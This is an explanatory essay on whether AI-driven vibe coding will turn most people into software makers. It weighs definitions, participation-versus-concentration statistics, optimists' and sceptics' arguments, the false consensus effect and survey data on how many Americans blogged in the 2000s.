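# Will vibe coding lead to mass software creation? The evidence from blogs, photo sharing, short video and software itself

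## What is vibe coding, and what would count as mass software creation?

Vibe coding means making software by telling an AI model what you want, running the code it returns and judging the result by how it behaves, without reading the code. The model is a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Until recently, anyone who wanted even a small program had to learn a programming language or find someone who knew one. Now a few sentences of description are often enough, and some technologists expect that nearly everyone will end up making software. Sceptics point to blogs, photo sharing and short video, where the tools also became easy to use but most people, they say, went on reading and watching. To settle this, the two sides must agree on what counts as making software and how many people would have to do it.

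### Karpathy's definition and what became of it

The term "vibe coding" dates from February 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, posted on X about a kind of coding in which one could "forget that the code even exists". Martin Fowler's *Vibe Coding* (2026) reprints the post in full. Karpathy spoke his requests aloud, asked for changes as small as halving the padding on a sidebar, and accepted every change without looking at it. He pasted error messages back without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

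So a person is vibe coding only if they don't review the code the model writes. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, published only weeks after the post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that if a model writes every line but a programmer then reads it, tests it and could explain it to a colleague, that is ordinary software development with a new tool. He was already worried that people were using the term for any code written with AI help.

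People continued to use the term broadly. Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) described vibe coding as making apps and websites "by merely writing prompts". Collins made it Word of the Year that November. By early 2026 the engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, was calling it a "suitcase term" that covered everything from a weekend hack to a disciplined professional workflow. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (Meske, Hermanns and colleagues, 2025) also defines it broadly, as humans and AI creating software together through natural-language dialogue, whether or not anyone reads the code.

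Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 papers, articles and posts in *Vibe Coding in Software Development* and arrived at two definitions. In the minimum version, a person states what they want mainly in natural language, and a model writes and revises the code. In Karpathy's stricter version, the person also reads little or none of the code, and accepts or rejects the result by watching it run. Of the 239 sources that defined vibe coding, 69% described it as turning natural language into code, and only 14% as development by people without programming training.

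Counts of AI-generated code can overstate vibe coding because they include code that people have read. In March 2025 the startup incubator Y Combinator reported that a quarter of its winter intake had codebases that were about 95% AI-generated. Meske and colleagues present the figure as a sign of vibe coding's rise. But as Luis Rijo points out in *Explaining vibe coding* (2026), the question covered all AI-generated code, whether or not anyone had read it, so founders who check their code carefully would also have answered yes.

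The narrow sense of vibe coding is better for the question of mass creation, because someone who can make software without reading the code doesn't need to know how to read it. But this sense no longer separates amateurs from professionals as cleanly as it did. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026), a software engineer with 25 years of experience, admits that he no longer reviews every line that AI writes, even for serious work. Researchers who want to know whether new people are making software therefore have to ask who the makers are as well as how they work.

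### One build, from request to running app

Karpathy also gave one of the fullest accounts of a single build, in *Vibe coding MenuGen*. In spring 2025 he wanted an app that would take a photograph of a restaurant menu and show a picture of each dish. He described the app to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI model (in this case Claude 3.7), and very quickly had a good-looking web page. He felt 80% done but was nearer 20%, because nothing behind the page worked yet.

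The app had to call a model run by OpenAI to read the menu and a different company's service to draw the dishes. Each needed an account and a secret key. Claude kept writing code for versions of these services that no longer existed, until Karpathy pasted in the current manuals. Once the app ran on his own computer, he tried to put it online, but the hosting service rejected the code. He fixed that, but the site still failed, and it took him an hour to discover that the secret keys had not been uploaded with the code. To add logins, he had to use another company's service, buy a domain name and spend a long time in Google's settings pages. Around then, he thought of quitting.

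Payments came last, and Claude made the serious mistake of matching them to customers by email address. A customer who signed up with one address and paid with another might never have received what they bought. Karpathy noticed, and Claude rewrote the code. Someone with no programming background might well have missed the mistake, since the app would have passed a quick test.

He had typed none of the code and had spent most of his effort on browser tabs and configuration. He wished for a platform with hosting, logins, payments and a database already in place, and looked forward to the day when anyone could publish an app "just as easily as they can make a TikTok".

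An app builder is more or less that platform. It turns a written request into a hosted, working app, with no programming tools to install. Lovable, Replit, Vercel's v0 and Google AI Studio are examples. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps on its own, usually working with files on the user's computer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples, and Cursor now works this way too. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents set up the environment a program needs, run it, diagnose the errors and rewrite the code.

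Coding agents and app builders feel alike to the user, who states a goal, lets the tool write and run something, says what looks wrong, and repeats. A coding agent leaves files that someone can open and inspect, while an app builder, Rijo notes, often leaves only a running service. Software made with an app builder is also easier to count, because the company behind it can say how many accounts and projects it hosts. A program that an agent writes on somebody's laptop may never appear in any public figure.

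The tools have improved a great deal since MenuGen. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Rijo, people building on Replit have been able to add subscriptions and app store billing by asking for them since April 2026, which removes much of the difficulty Karpathy had. In a professional example from Willison (2026), the developer of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had agents rewrite it in another programming language in eleven days, a change of more than a million lines. More casual users can play Spawn, an online game whose world they alter by typing requests. Willison opened it on a phone and within a few minutes had added a castle and a dragon, and was riding the dragon around the castle.

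It is debatable whether the dragon counts as software. It is code that runs because a person asked for it, but most players would say they were playing a game. As more products take requests like this, surveys will need a rule for whether to count the code they produce, and that choice could change the totals a lot.

### Five levels of making

"Made software with AI" can describe very different achievements, and it helps to separate five of them.

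1. The person has tried it: they typed a request and got something back.
2. They have finished something, meaning that it did the job they wanted at least once.
3. They still use it some weeks later.
4. They have published it. Programmers call a version made available to others a release, whether it appears in an app store or at a web address.
5. It has found other users, people who chose to run it and had no hand in making it.

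Companies can easily count the first level and like to announce it. The second and third are harder to count because often only the maker knows whether a program has reached them. The levels don't always follow in order, since someone can publish an app and never open it again. Someone can also rely every day on a program that nobody else will ever see. This is personal software, meaning a program made only for its maker or a handful of people. It can stop at the third level and still do everything it was made to do. Fowler thinks vibe coding suits this kind of software best because unread code can hide security holes and errors.

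The third level fits disposable software poorly, though. In February 2026 Willison (2026) vibe coded a Mac presentation app the night before giving a talk. An app like that could serve its whole purpose in one day, so a survey that covered only programs still in use a month later could miss it. For disposable software, it is better to ask whether the person keeps making such programs when the need arises.

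The third level, read generously, seems the right test of mass creation. People meet it if they keep using software they have made, or keep making software as they need it. Trying is too weak a test, since curiosity alone can lead huge numbers of people to try a technology in the year it is famous. Finding other users is too strict, because it rules out the custom tools that Willison and many other enthusiasts imagine people making for themselves. Willison has come to use a similar test for quality. Because an agent can now produce tidy code with thorough tests in half an hour, he puts more trust in a program that someone has used every day for two weeks.

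### Participation rate and concentration

The participation rate is the share of a stated population that makes something in a stated period. Concentration is the share of all output that comes from the most active creators, such as the top tenth. People often confuse the two, and even more often they leave out the population and the period.

Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000 account holders. Since it opened, 300 of them have made at least one program, and 50 did so last month. Ten people have made 80% of the programs on it.

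| Claim | Who is in the count | Out of whom | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30% create" | 300 people who have ever made a program | 1,000 account holders | Since the service opened |
| "5% create" | 50 people who made one last month | 1,000 account holders | One month |
| "1% create nearly all of it" | The 10 most active makers, with 80% of the programs | 1,000 account holders | Since the service opened |

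All three claims are true of the same service on the same day, though an enthusiast would quote the first and a sceptic the third. The third measures concentration, so it doesn't show how many people take part. It would be true if the other 990 had made one small program each, or if 980 of them had made nothing.

The percentages also depend on which population is counted. If the service operates in a town of 20,000 adults where nobody makes software any other way, the same 300 people are 30% of account holders but 1.5% of the town's adults, and last month's 50 are 0.25% of the town's adults. People who open an account with an app builder have already shown an interest in making apps, so a rate among account holders will nearly always make the technology look more widely used than it is. The ten people in the third claim are 1% of account holders but a little over 3% of those who have made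 anything.

The period matters as much as the population. The number of people who "have ever made" something can't fall while their accounts stay open. If all 300 makers gave up tomorrow, the company could still claim "30% create" on its website next year. A monthly rate is more informative because it can fall, but it misses people who build something twice a year. It also doesn't show the yearly rate, which could be as low as 5% if the same 50 people make something every month, or several times that if the makers change from month to month. The natural test of a claim that nearly everyone will make software is the share of all adults who have made some in a recent period, such as the past month or year.

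### More software, or more makers

In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy wrote that programming had become "something anyone can do". He also predicted in the essay, which the blogger lngnmn2 quotes in order to attack in *vibecoding explained*, that trained professionals will write a lot of software that would otherwise never exist. Both effects increase the amount of software, but only the first increases the number of people who make it.

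The invented service shows why the total number of programs can be a misleading measure of how many people make them. Suppose its 300 makers have produced 2,000 programs. The top ten made 1,600 of these, an average of 160 each, and the other 290 made 400, an average of about 1.4 each. If the top ten get better coding agents and produce another 1,600, the total rises by 80% and their share reaches 89%, but the participation rate stays at 30%. If instead 300 people who had never made a program each make one, the participation rate doubles to 60%, but the total rises by only 15%.

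Something like the first case is visible on GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. Monthly commits, which are saved sets of changes, reached 7.38 billion in September 2026, more than five times the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In the same month, agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a project, up from 17% in March. New repositories, the folders that hold projects, were appearing at 30.3 million a month, a rate that Willison says doubled during the year. The number of people using GitHub cannot have grown as fast as commits did. According to heise online's article *GitHub*, the site had just over 180 million users in October 2025, including 36 million who had joined in the previous twelve months, an increase of about a quarter. If new users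 alone explained a fivefold rise in commits, GitHub would have needed more than 900 million users a year later.

The effect is clearer within single organisations. Amazon's cloud division built one testing tool with many agents, which made 29,684 commits in three weeks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September, and one of its engineers says that Claude is by far the heaviest user of the system that stores them. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), presents the company's record year as growth that reached "every kind of builder". Totals of commits and repositories cannot establish this, though it may be true, because one engineer with enough agents can now produce more of both in a month than a large number of beginners.

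## Why do some expect everyone to build software, and why do others doubt it?

The total amount of code cannot show how many people make software, so forecasts of mass creation must rest on an argument about what people will want to do. Investors, journalists and people who had just built their first app made that argument in essays from the spring of 2025 onwards. Sceptics, many of whom also work in the software business or write about it, replied with essays. Hardly anyone on either side cites much data. The optimists' argument has several steps, and the objections are much stronger against some steps than others.

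### The optimists' case in four steps

Anish Acharya (2026) makes the boldest version of this prediction in *Software's YouTube Moment is Happening Now*. Acharya, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares software with film. Directors once needed a studio's permission and money. From the late 1980s, a few outsiders, including Quentin Tarantino, got started on small budgets, and later phone cameras and YouTube let anyone put out a video. He says software has likewise moved from an age of experts with tens of millions of dollars, to an age of outsiders who founded startups, and now to its YouTube age.

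Other writers supply parts of the case that Acharya passes over quickly. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Lack of skill and money is what stopped most people from making software.
2. Most people have many small problems that software could solve.
3. Once building is easy, they will notice these problems and choose to build.
4. Seeing other people build will spread the habit.

If all four are true, most people will end up making software and will keep doing it. Few of the optimists go that far in print. When Acharya writes that anyone can now ship an app, he is talking about ability. A few months earlier, in *The Future of the Web is the History of YouTube*, Acharya (2025) expected the makers who succeed to be "a certain kind of professional", much like today's YouTubers. He also thinks the general story about vibe coding everything is "flat wrong", according to a16z's *Anish Acharya*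 (2026), the summary of a podcast about whether AI will kill off paid business software.

His colleague Justine Moore (2026), in *Most People Can't Vibe Code. Here's How We Fix That*, forecasts "millions of people building software who never thought they could". The United States has about 270 million adults, and 1% of them would be 2.7 million people. Her forecast could therefore come true if only 2% or 3% of adults built software.

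The unqualified claim that everyone will build software appears more often in essays by sceptics, who attack it, than in essays by proponents, but the sceptics did not invent it. Acharya ends by saying that soon nobody will have any excuse not to make software, which suggests he thinks most people would like to.

### Skill and cost

Optimists have good examples of people who were held back by cost and a lack of skill. In the 2010s Gina Chua led technology development for the 2,500-person newsroom at Reuters, where developers were so scarce that every tool needed a business case and a place on a long-term plan. By 2025 she was at Semafor, a news site with a newsroom of 40, where she and another journalist, neither of them a technologist, were building tools between their other duties. *The ease of vibe coding could upend the economics of scarcity* (Chua, 2025) describes a bot they made to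 check copy against the house style, a program that suggests headlines and another that predicts angry tweets. Chua had made two more tools the day before the column, one of them on a whim. She thinks a tool may now be worth her time even if it helps only two or three colleagues, which could never have been true at Reuters.

A writer for Scientific American tried several earlier vibe coding tools and often got stuck on problems that a better coder could easily have solved. Claude Code made the writer feel that anybody could vibe code, and the writer compared its arrival to that of Excel in 1985 and GarageBand, Apple's music-making program, in 2004.

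Some doubters reply that building software still takes skill. Moore, who has no engineering background, succeeds with about half the projects she starts. Jasmine Sun, a writer on AI and former product manager at Substack, first used Claude Code to join three PDFs for a grant application, which took her half an hour. Sun (2026), in *claude code psychosis*, recalls that she couldn't work out how to start it, then found it was running on a weaker model, then spent ten minutes learning how to undo her own typing. Difficulties like these may not last. Moore devotes her essay to arguing for products that need no setup, and app builders have already removed some of the obstacles that nearly stopped Karpathy from finishing MenuGen.

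Better products are less likely to remove what Joan Westenberg, in *AI twitter's favourite lie*, calls the "conceptualisation barrier". Even with no technical work left, someone still has to know what they want, describe it clearly, judge the result and try again. She points out that demonstrations use apps like to-do lists, calculators and simple games, where everybody already knows what the program should do. Most problems aren't that well defined, and many people can't say exactly what is wrong or what they want fixed.

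Jason Fried, co-founder of the software company 37signals, also points to the work of maintaining software. In *A bespoke software revolution?*, he asks what a three-person accounting firm overwhelmed by paperwork would want from AI. He thinks it would want the paperwork gone. A program of its own would be "another job on top of the job", because somebody has to look after it.

Fried is writing about systems that a business depends on, and he is probably right about those. His objection is much weaker for the kind of app Acharya describes in *Disposable Software* (2025), such as a maths game that let his children earn screen time and a miniature Instagram where they could post pictures of the family cat, because little is lost if one breaks. Cost and lack of skill did keep some people from building software, as Chua's case shows, but without those barriers people still have to decide what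 to make and, if it is important, keep it running.

### Problems that software can solve

Sun writes in her essay that most people's problems are not "software-shaped", a conclusion she reached by building software herself. She had Claude find text messages she had forgotten to answer, and realised that she hadn't answered them because she didn't want to. She had also tried countless apps to shut out distractions, but could procrastinate just as well by staring at a wall. No program gave her something new to say, which is the hard part of her job.

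Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, makes a broader version of the same objection in *THE PEOPLE DO NOT YEARN FOR AUTOMATION*. He coins the term "software brain" for the habit of seeing the whole world as databases that one can control with structured language. He thinks the habit works well in business, where so much of the activity is already collecting data and acting on it repeatedly, but fails elsewhere. His longest example is the law. Lawyers, like programmers, use formal language and precedent to produce effects in the world, but nobody can be sure of a verdict just by applying the statutes to the facts of a case. Private life fits the model even less well. A person's email may be in Gmail, their messages in iMessage and their workouts in Peloton, and Patel finds that people recoil when asked to connect it all.

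These are good observations, but they weaken the premise less than they seem to. The optimists only need most people to have a few problems that a small program would ease, even if the rest are about money, health and other people. Sun, by her own account, had several: the PDFs, a stream of audio and video that she would rather read, and a record of her meals. Patel grants that regular people use Excel and Airtable to plan weddings.

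Some optimists think people will make software even without a problem to solve. Acharya expects software to become a form of expression, and thinks people will make a funny app with about as much effort as a funny post. One of his examples is Riley Walz, a developer known for projects such as a map of San Francisco's parking officers. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes how its writer made three Mac apps in a month. Only one did anything useful that the App Store didn't already offer, but the writer found making them a delight. Fun is a real motive that sceptics mostly overlook, but it may not be a common one, since many cheap and enjoyable hobbies never attract more than a small part of the public.

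### Noticing the problem and choosing to build

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, where the sceptics' case is strongest. Sun thinks that most people who have a problem software could solve won't recognise it as one. Her friend Lucas Gelfond compared the skill of spotting such problems to parkour, the sport of running and jumping across a city, in which people learn to see a wall as something to run up. Programmers have a similar "software vision". To rename a week's worth of holiday photos, they write a command, while everyone else clicks on the files one by one.

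The technology analyst Benedict Evans similarly argues in *AI, tools and transformation* that most people are not tool builders. A first-rate divorce lawyer, he writes, spends the day thinking about clients and cases, not about what better legal software might do. Evans is writing about companies, and he sees this pattern in how their staff use AI assistants. A few use them a great deal, more use them a couple of times a week, and many hardly use them at all. The design studio Big Medium quotes his earlier remark that the users of successful software "generally didn't see the problem, didn't see how you would solve it".

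This last piece of evidence is flawed because successful software is an unrepresentative sample. A program can become a successful product only if very many people have the problem it solves. Obvious problems that only five people had never became products, since nobody could make money from them, but those are the problems personal software is supposed to address. Chua, for example, knew that her newsroom had a house style and that reporters departed from it. Evans also describes office workers who improvise solutions in spreadsheets and shared folders whenever the official system can't handle a case, so he clearly doesn't think only engineers notice problems.

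The share of adults who make software depends heavily on whether most people occasionally notice and act on a problem that software could solve, or a few people do so regularly. Suppose every adult meets 20 problems a year that a small program would solve, and people notice and act on 5% of them. If everyone has the same 5% chance each time, the probability of letting all 20 go by is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so the other 64% of adults would make some software that year. But if 5% of adults act on every such problem and the rest never act on any, the average is still 5% but only 5% of adults make software. Evans and Fried in effect assume the second case, because they think of builders as a kind of person, while the optimists' prediction requires something closer to the first.

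People who notice a problem may still prefer to buy a solution. Westenberg takes subscription software as proof that customers will pay every month to avoid building or even configuring anything. They don't want to make a budgeting app when a company will sell them one that works. She writes that most people, given a magic wand, would wish for their software to work properly with no effort from them. This argument seems right for common needs, but it is weaker for Chua's style checker, because no company sells one for Semafor's house rules and Chua had to make one or do without.

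Patel doubts that people want the result at all, however they get it. In *The people do not yearn for automation*, Willison (2026) praises Patel's essay and quotes its central passage, in which Patel writes that regular people "don't see the opportunity to write code as an opportunity at all". Patel has automated the lights, shades and heating in his own house. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent more than a decade trying to interest the public in doing the same, and have failed. Smart homes are a fair comparison, though they also require people to buy and install equipment, and a light switch already works very well.

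He also relies on polls in which Americans say they dislike AI. In one by Quinnipiac, over half said they expect it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But he also notes that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. People can evidently resent a technology and still use it regularly, so the polls are weak evidence of how many will build with it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from someone who started building software without meaning to. In Every's *It's Me, Hi. I'm the Vibe Coder* (2025), a writer with no coding background describes spending a Saturday morning on a workflow tool and coming across a post on X, liked by about a thousand people, that read "There is no consumer desire to 'make apps.'" The writer replies that marketers, editors and researchers understand their own problems better than any engineer, and now have tools they can use in their own language. But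 the writer doesn't expect everyone to become a developer, since YouTube didn't turn everyone into a filmmaker. The essay refutes the post taken literally, because at least one such person exists, but it doesn't show how many others there are.

AI may also make it unnecessary for people to build software themselves. Evans points out that a user can ask a model to do a task instead of asking it to make a tool for the task. Moore admires Poke, an assistant that people use by texting it. If an assistant notices a chore, writes code to handle it and reports that it is done, the user needs neither software vision nor a wish to build. A great deal of new software would then run on behalf of ordinary people, but it would be a stretch to say that they had made it.

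### Whether the habit spreads

Acharya's fourth premise is that people make "mimetic" decisions, meaning they copy what they see others do. Many people who post videos say they started because they had watched others do it, and he expects software to spread among friends the same way.

His example fits his argument awkwardly. He writes that if someone announced they wanted to quit their job and make videos, you would roll your eyes, because starting is so easy that you would wonder why they hadn't. He means to show that the barriers are low, but the person he describes has seen countless others make videos, says they want to make them, has a camera in their pocket, and still doesn't.

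Moore and Sun both describe people who have seen others build software but have not taken it up themselves. Moore thinks that people who come across a vibe coding demonstration watch it as they would a video of a backflip, impressed but with no thought of trying it. In Sun's version, you tell a friend that they can now have any app they like, and the friend says "Cool!", means to think of an idea, and forgets.

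There is some evidence that imitation gets people to build software for a while. The blog post *my non programmer friends built apps* describes a wave of acquaintances, many of them product managers, who followed the advertisements, signed up for Lovable and similar services, and announced on LinkedIn what they could now do. The apps are now nowhere to be found, and the friends have gone quiet and paused their subscriptions. This is one blogger's circle, and another blogger might know people who kept going. But it is consistent with the idea that fashion can get people to try something without giving them a reason to continue.

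### The tech-bubble critique

Several of the sceptics also doubt that the people who believe these premises are typical. Fried says the people excited about custom software are software makers, whose feeds are full of other software makers. Evans says people in "the Silicon Valley bubble" forget how unusual tool builders are. Westenberg, who builds things and loves it, calls enthusiasts like her "a self-selected sample of tinkerers and builders".

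The critique rests on two claims. The first is that vibe coding enthusiasts are self-selected, because they took it up when they already liked building things or were close to people who do. The second is that they treat what they and their friends enjoy as a guide to what the public will want. If both claims are true, the enthusiasts' excitement is poor evidence about anyone else.

The self-selection is easy to confirm, partly because the optimists admit it. Moore describes the people drawn to vibe coding as developers, founders, designers and product managers who know what a terminal is, and puts them at "maybe 1% of the population". That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and she doesn't say which population she means. When Sun began looking into the subject in May 2025, the only people building apps seemed to work in tech already. Acharya's showcase of new creators includes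 a dashboard for MRI scans by "Tobi" and a film recommender by "Marc". He gives only their first names, apparently because he expects his readers to know who they are.

Even the non-programmers have worked close to technology. Chua used to run technology development for a newsroom, Sun was a product manager, and the Every essayist works for a publication about AI. All three now build software without being able to code, but none of them is much like Fried's accountants.

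A well-known finding in psychology, the false consensus effect, supports the claim about generalising. Ross, Greene and House, in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, a man films you praising a supermarket and asks to use the film in an advertisement. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each action, then said what they would do themselves.

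| Choice in the story | Students who would make it | Estimate by those students | Estimate by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Vote to write term papers individually | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% |
| Pay a speeding fine and not contest it | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% |
| Vote for cuts to the space programme | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% |

In all four stories, students who would make a given choice thought it was more common than the other students did, by an average of about 17 percentage points. Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect* counts 115 tests of this effect, and Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, report a moderate average effect, equivalent to a correlation of 0.31. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that the speeding-fine result also held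 up in Many Labs 2, a large replication project.

Ross and colleagues defined the effect as a difference between two groups' estimates, not as a tendency to think that most people are like oneself. They noted that someone who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would. Nor does the effect guarantee an overestimate. Students who preferred to write papers individually estimated that 67% of students shared their preference, when 80% did. Applied to vibe coding, the finding predicts that people who build software will give a higher estimate of the public's interest than people who don't, but not that the higher estimate is the wrong one.

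It may also apply only weakly here. Choi and Cha note that a second study from 1977 found a strong effect for political expectations and personal problems but no significant effect for personal activities, the category that making apps at the weekend would fall into. A direct test would ask builders and non-builders to guess how many people want to build, and none of the essayists has done this.

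Some of the gap between the two views is reasonable, because people can sensibly learn something from their own case. Suppose someone has no idea how common a taste is and regards every possible share of the population as equally likely. By the ordinary rules of probability, they should estimate that two-thirds of people have the taste if they have it themselves, and one-third if they don't. The error comes from treating a hundred people in one's feed as a hundred more independent cases. Those people are in the feed because they share the interest, and people who don't want to make an app don't post screenshots of one.

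Sceptics can project their tastes too. Fried offers no evidence for the claim that most people don't like computers, and someone who finds building software tedious will find it easy to believe that others do. Westenberg and Patel are less open to this criticism because they are arguing against their own enthusiasms. Westenberg might well build her own customer database, and Patel calls himself a "full-on smart home sicko".

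Even if the critique is right on both counts, the forecast could still be true, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Early users of any technology are unusual, so we would see a self-selected 1% in 2026 whether vibe coding was about to spread to everybody or stay where it is. The critique removes enthusiasts' testimony as a support for the forecast, but sceptics need evidence about the public to argue that the forecast is wrong. Westenberg offers some when she recalls that desktop publishing in the 1980s turned few people into newsletter designers, and that most small businesses still pay someone to make their website or never touch the template, though she gives no figures.

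### Who gains from the forecast

In November 2025 Acharya and Moore (2025), in *Investing in Wabi*, announced that a16z was leading a $20 million first round of funding for Wabi, a service where people make small apps by asking for them and can use or alter one another's. They wrote that people might one day look back on "the pre-Wabi era" with bafflement. Acharya's essay on software's YouTube moment, published the following January, and Moore's essay, published that February, both recommend Wabi by name. Neither mentions the investment in its text, although each page carries the firm's standard legal notice, which links to a list of its holdings.

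Moore's "maybe 1%" is less of a concession than it looks, because an investor in a consumer app builder has an interest in saying that existing tools have failed to reach ordinary people and that a better product would. The essay ends by inviting founders working on the problem to get in touch. Companies that sell app builders and coding agents gain more directly, since each new maker is a possible subscriber. The company Every sells subscriptions to people who want to get better at using AI. On the other side, 37signals sells finished software to small businesses, so Fried would lose customers if those businesses all began to make their own.

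This is a reason to give little weight to what any of them say the public wants unless they bring evidence, and to check the user figures that vendors publish, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### Demand that appears after the tool exists

The optimists' best reply is that nobody can know what people want to make until they can make it. Acharya asks his readers to imagine someone in 2006 looking at a hundred cable channels and concluding that the world had enough video, since hardly anyone was asking for more. YouTube was then about a year old, and its later audience showed that the world had been short of video all along. He thinks the world is now short of software in the same way, because about 20 million developers have decided what everyone else gets to use. In a passage that Willison quotes, Paul Ford, a writer who explained vibe coding for The New York Times, similarly worries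 that something big is coming and that "normal people are not able to see it".

Evans accepts much of this. He remarks that people first reacted to many products they now use every day by asking "Why would I want that?", and that what mattered most in earlier technology shifts was work nobody had imagined beforehand. But his examples, like Acharya's, are of people who came to want a product that somebody else had made. Millions of people turned out to want to watch MrBeast's videos, which doesn't show how many ever wanted to film anything themselves. Even if the world is very short of software, a few hundred thousand busy people with coding agents could supply it.

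Sun's experience is better evidence for the optimists than anything in Acharya's essays, because she discovered a wish to build. For months she didn't use Claude Code because she couldn't think of anything to do with it. A few days after the struggle with the PDFs, a friend sent her a voice memo and a colleague sent her a video. She was converting both to text, as she always did, when she realized that a program could do this. She built one, made it look like Microsoft Word 2003, and was soon making sites for fun. In her case, software vision came from using the tool. If that is typical, surveys of people who have never tried vibe coding will badly underestimate how many would enjoy it. But she is only one person, and she had spent part of her career turning users' complaints into instructions for engineers. She also thinks all this building made her less productive.

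Stated loosely, the reply can excuse any failure. The makers of smart-home equipment, for example, could have said for ten years that demand was about to appear. The reply becomes testable when it is stated as a prediction that many people who have used the tool, including people who weren't tinkerers before, will find more uses for it and still be building months later. Blogging tested the same hypothesis a generation ago, when free tools let anyone with an internet connection publish and find out whether they had anything they wanted to write.

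## How many people wrote blogs once blogging was easy?

Most of the first bloggers wrote their pages by hand in HTML and copied each new entry to a server themselves, according to The History of the Web's *The Evolution of Blogging*. Justin Hall was still coding every entry by hand when eWeek's *The Cult of Blog* quoted him, and he thought most people didn't have the patience for it.

In July 1999 a Toronto programmer named Andrew Smales launched Pitas, which let people keep a blog without knowing HTML. Blogger followed in August and soon became the biggest service of its kind, according to Newswatch's *A Brief History of Weblogs* (2003). *The Button That Made Publishing Feel Easy* (2026) describes Blogger's home page that October. Users typed a post into a form, Blogger fitted it into a template, and a "Save to Server" button sent the finished page to their own website. People without a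 website could use a service that stored the blog for them. Both options were free. In February 2003 the internet writer Clay Shirky wrote in *Power Laws, Weblogs, and Inequality* that starting a blog was barely harder than getting online. Skill and money, the barriers in the optimists' first premise, had more or less gone for blogging.

### What people expected

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, promoted the name "Web 2.0" for a web that its users would help to make. In *What Is Web 2.0* (O'Reilly, 2007), an essay he first posted in 2005, he wrote that blogging was replacing personal websites and participation was replacing publishing. But he expected "only a small percentage of users" to go to the trouble of adding something deliberately (quoted in arj.no's *Web 2.0*, 2006).

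Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, went much further in *We Are the Web* (Kelly, 2005). He extrapolated from the growth of books, albums and blogs to a near future in which everyone alive would, on average, write a song and a book, make a video, "craft a weblog, and code a program". He evidently meant that everyone would make things, not that a few people would make thousands of each, because he asked who would be left as a consumer and answered "No one."

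The software developer Tim Bray joked in *State of the Blogosphere* (2006) that everybody in the world was on track to have a blog "by 2009 or so". There were about 37 million blogs in April 2006, and the number was doubling every six months. If that rate had continued, blogs would have outnumbered people in a little under four years.

### How many people blogged

The best evidence on the number of bloggers, as opposed to blogs, comes from American telephone surveys. *Bloggers* (Lenhart and Fox, 2006), a Pew Internet & American Life Project report, used interviews with 7,012 adults between November 2005 and April 2006. Of the 4,753 who were internet users, 8% kept a blog, equivalent to about 12 million American adults, and 39% read blogs. Since roughly a third of the adults interviewed weren't online, bloggers made up 5% or 6% of all American adults.

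Blogging was a small hobby for most bloggers. In longer interviews with 233 of them, 59% said they spent an hour or two a week on it, and 52% said they wrote mostly for themselves. Only 7% called money a major reason. Before blogging or outside it, 54% had never published anything. If that holds for all 12 million bloggers in the United States, free tools had produced roughly six million first-time authors there within seven years.

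After that the rate stopped rising. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2010 that surveys since 2005 had consistently found about one in ten online adults keeping a blog. But blogging became less common among young people. The share of online teenagers who blogged fell from 28% in 2006 to 14% in 2009. Among internet users aged 18 to 29 the share fell from 24% to 15% in two years, while among those aged 30 and over it rose from 7% to 11%.

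In 2011 The New York Times used the teenage figures to report that blogs were waning. *Another misleading story reports that blogs 'r' dead* (Rosenberg, 2011) rightly accused the newspaper of cherry-picking, because it had not shown a fall in the total. *Blogging Drift* (ma.tt, 2011), by a co-founder of the blogging service WordPress, added that visitors to Blogger had risen 9% in a year to 323 million. But nearly all of those visitors must have been readers, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people were writing.

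### Blogs started and blogs kept up

David Sifry, the founder of the blog search engine Technorati, announced in *State of the Blogosphere, August 2006* that it had found its 50 millionth blog and that people were starting 175,000 more every day. These were counts of blogs ever created. Malik, a technology journalist, pointed out that 1.6 million posts a day across 50 million blogs came to 0.032 posts per blog per day, or about one a month.

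| Date | Blogs tracked | Blogs updated recently | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 35 million | 3.9 million at least weekly | 1.2 million |
| July 2006 | 50 million | Not given | 1.6 million |
| September 2008 | 133 million | 7.4 million in the past 120 days, 1.5 million in the past week | 900,000 |

The weekly figure for 2006 appears in Writers Write's *Blogosphere Still Doubling Every Six Months* (2006), and the last row comes from Sifry's *Technorati's State of the Blogosphere September 2008* (2008). In under two and a half years the number of blogs nearly quadrupled, while the number with a post in a given week fell by more than half. Some of that fall may not be real, because Sifry mentions removing many spam blogs in the meantime, and those would have been among the busiest. Even so, the total number of blogs alone would have suggested that blogging was booming throughout.

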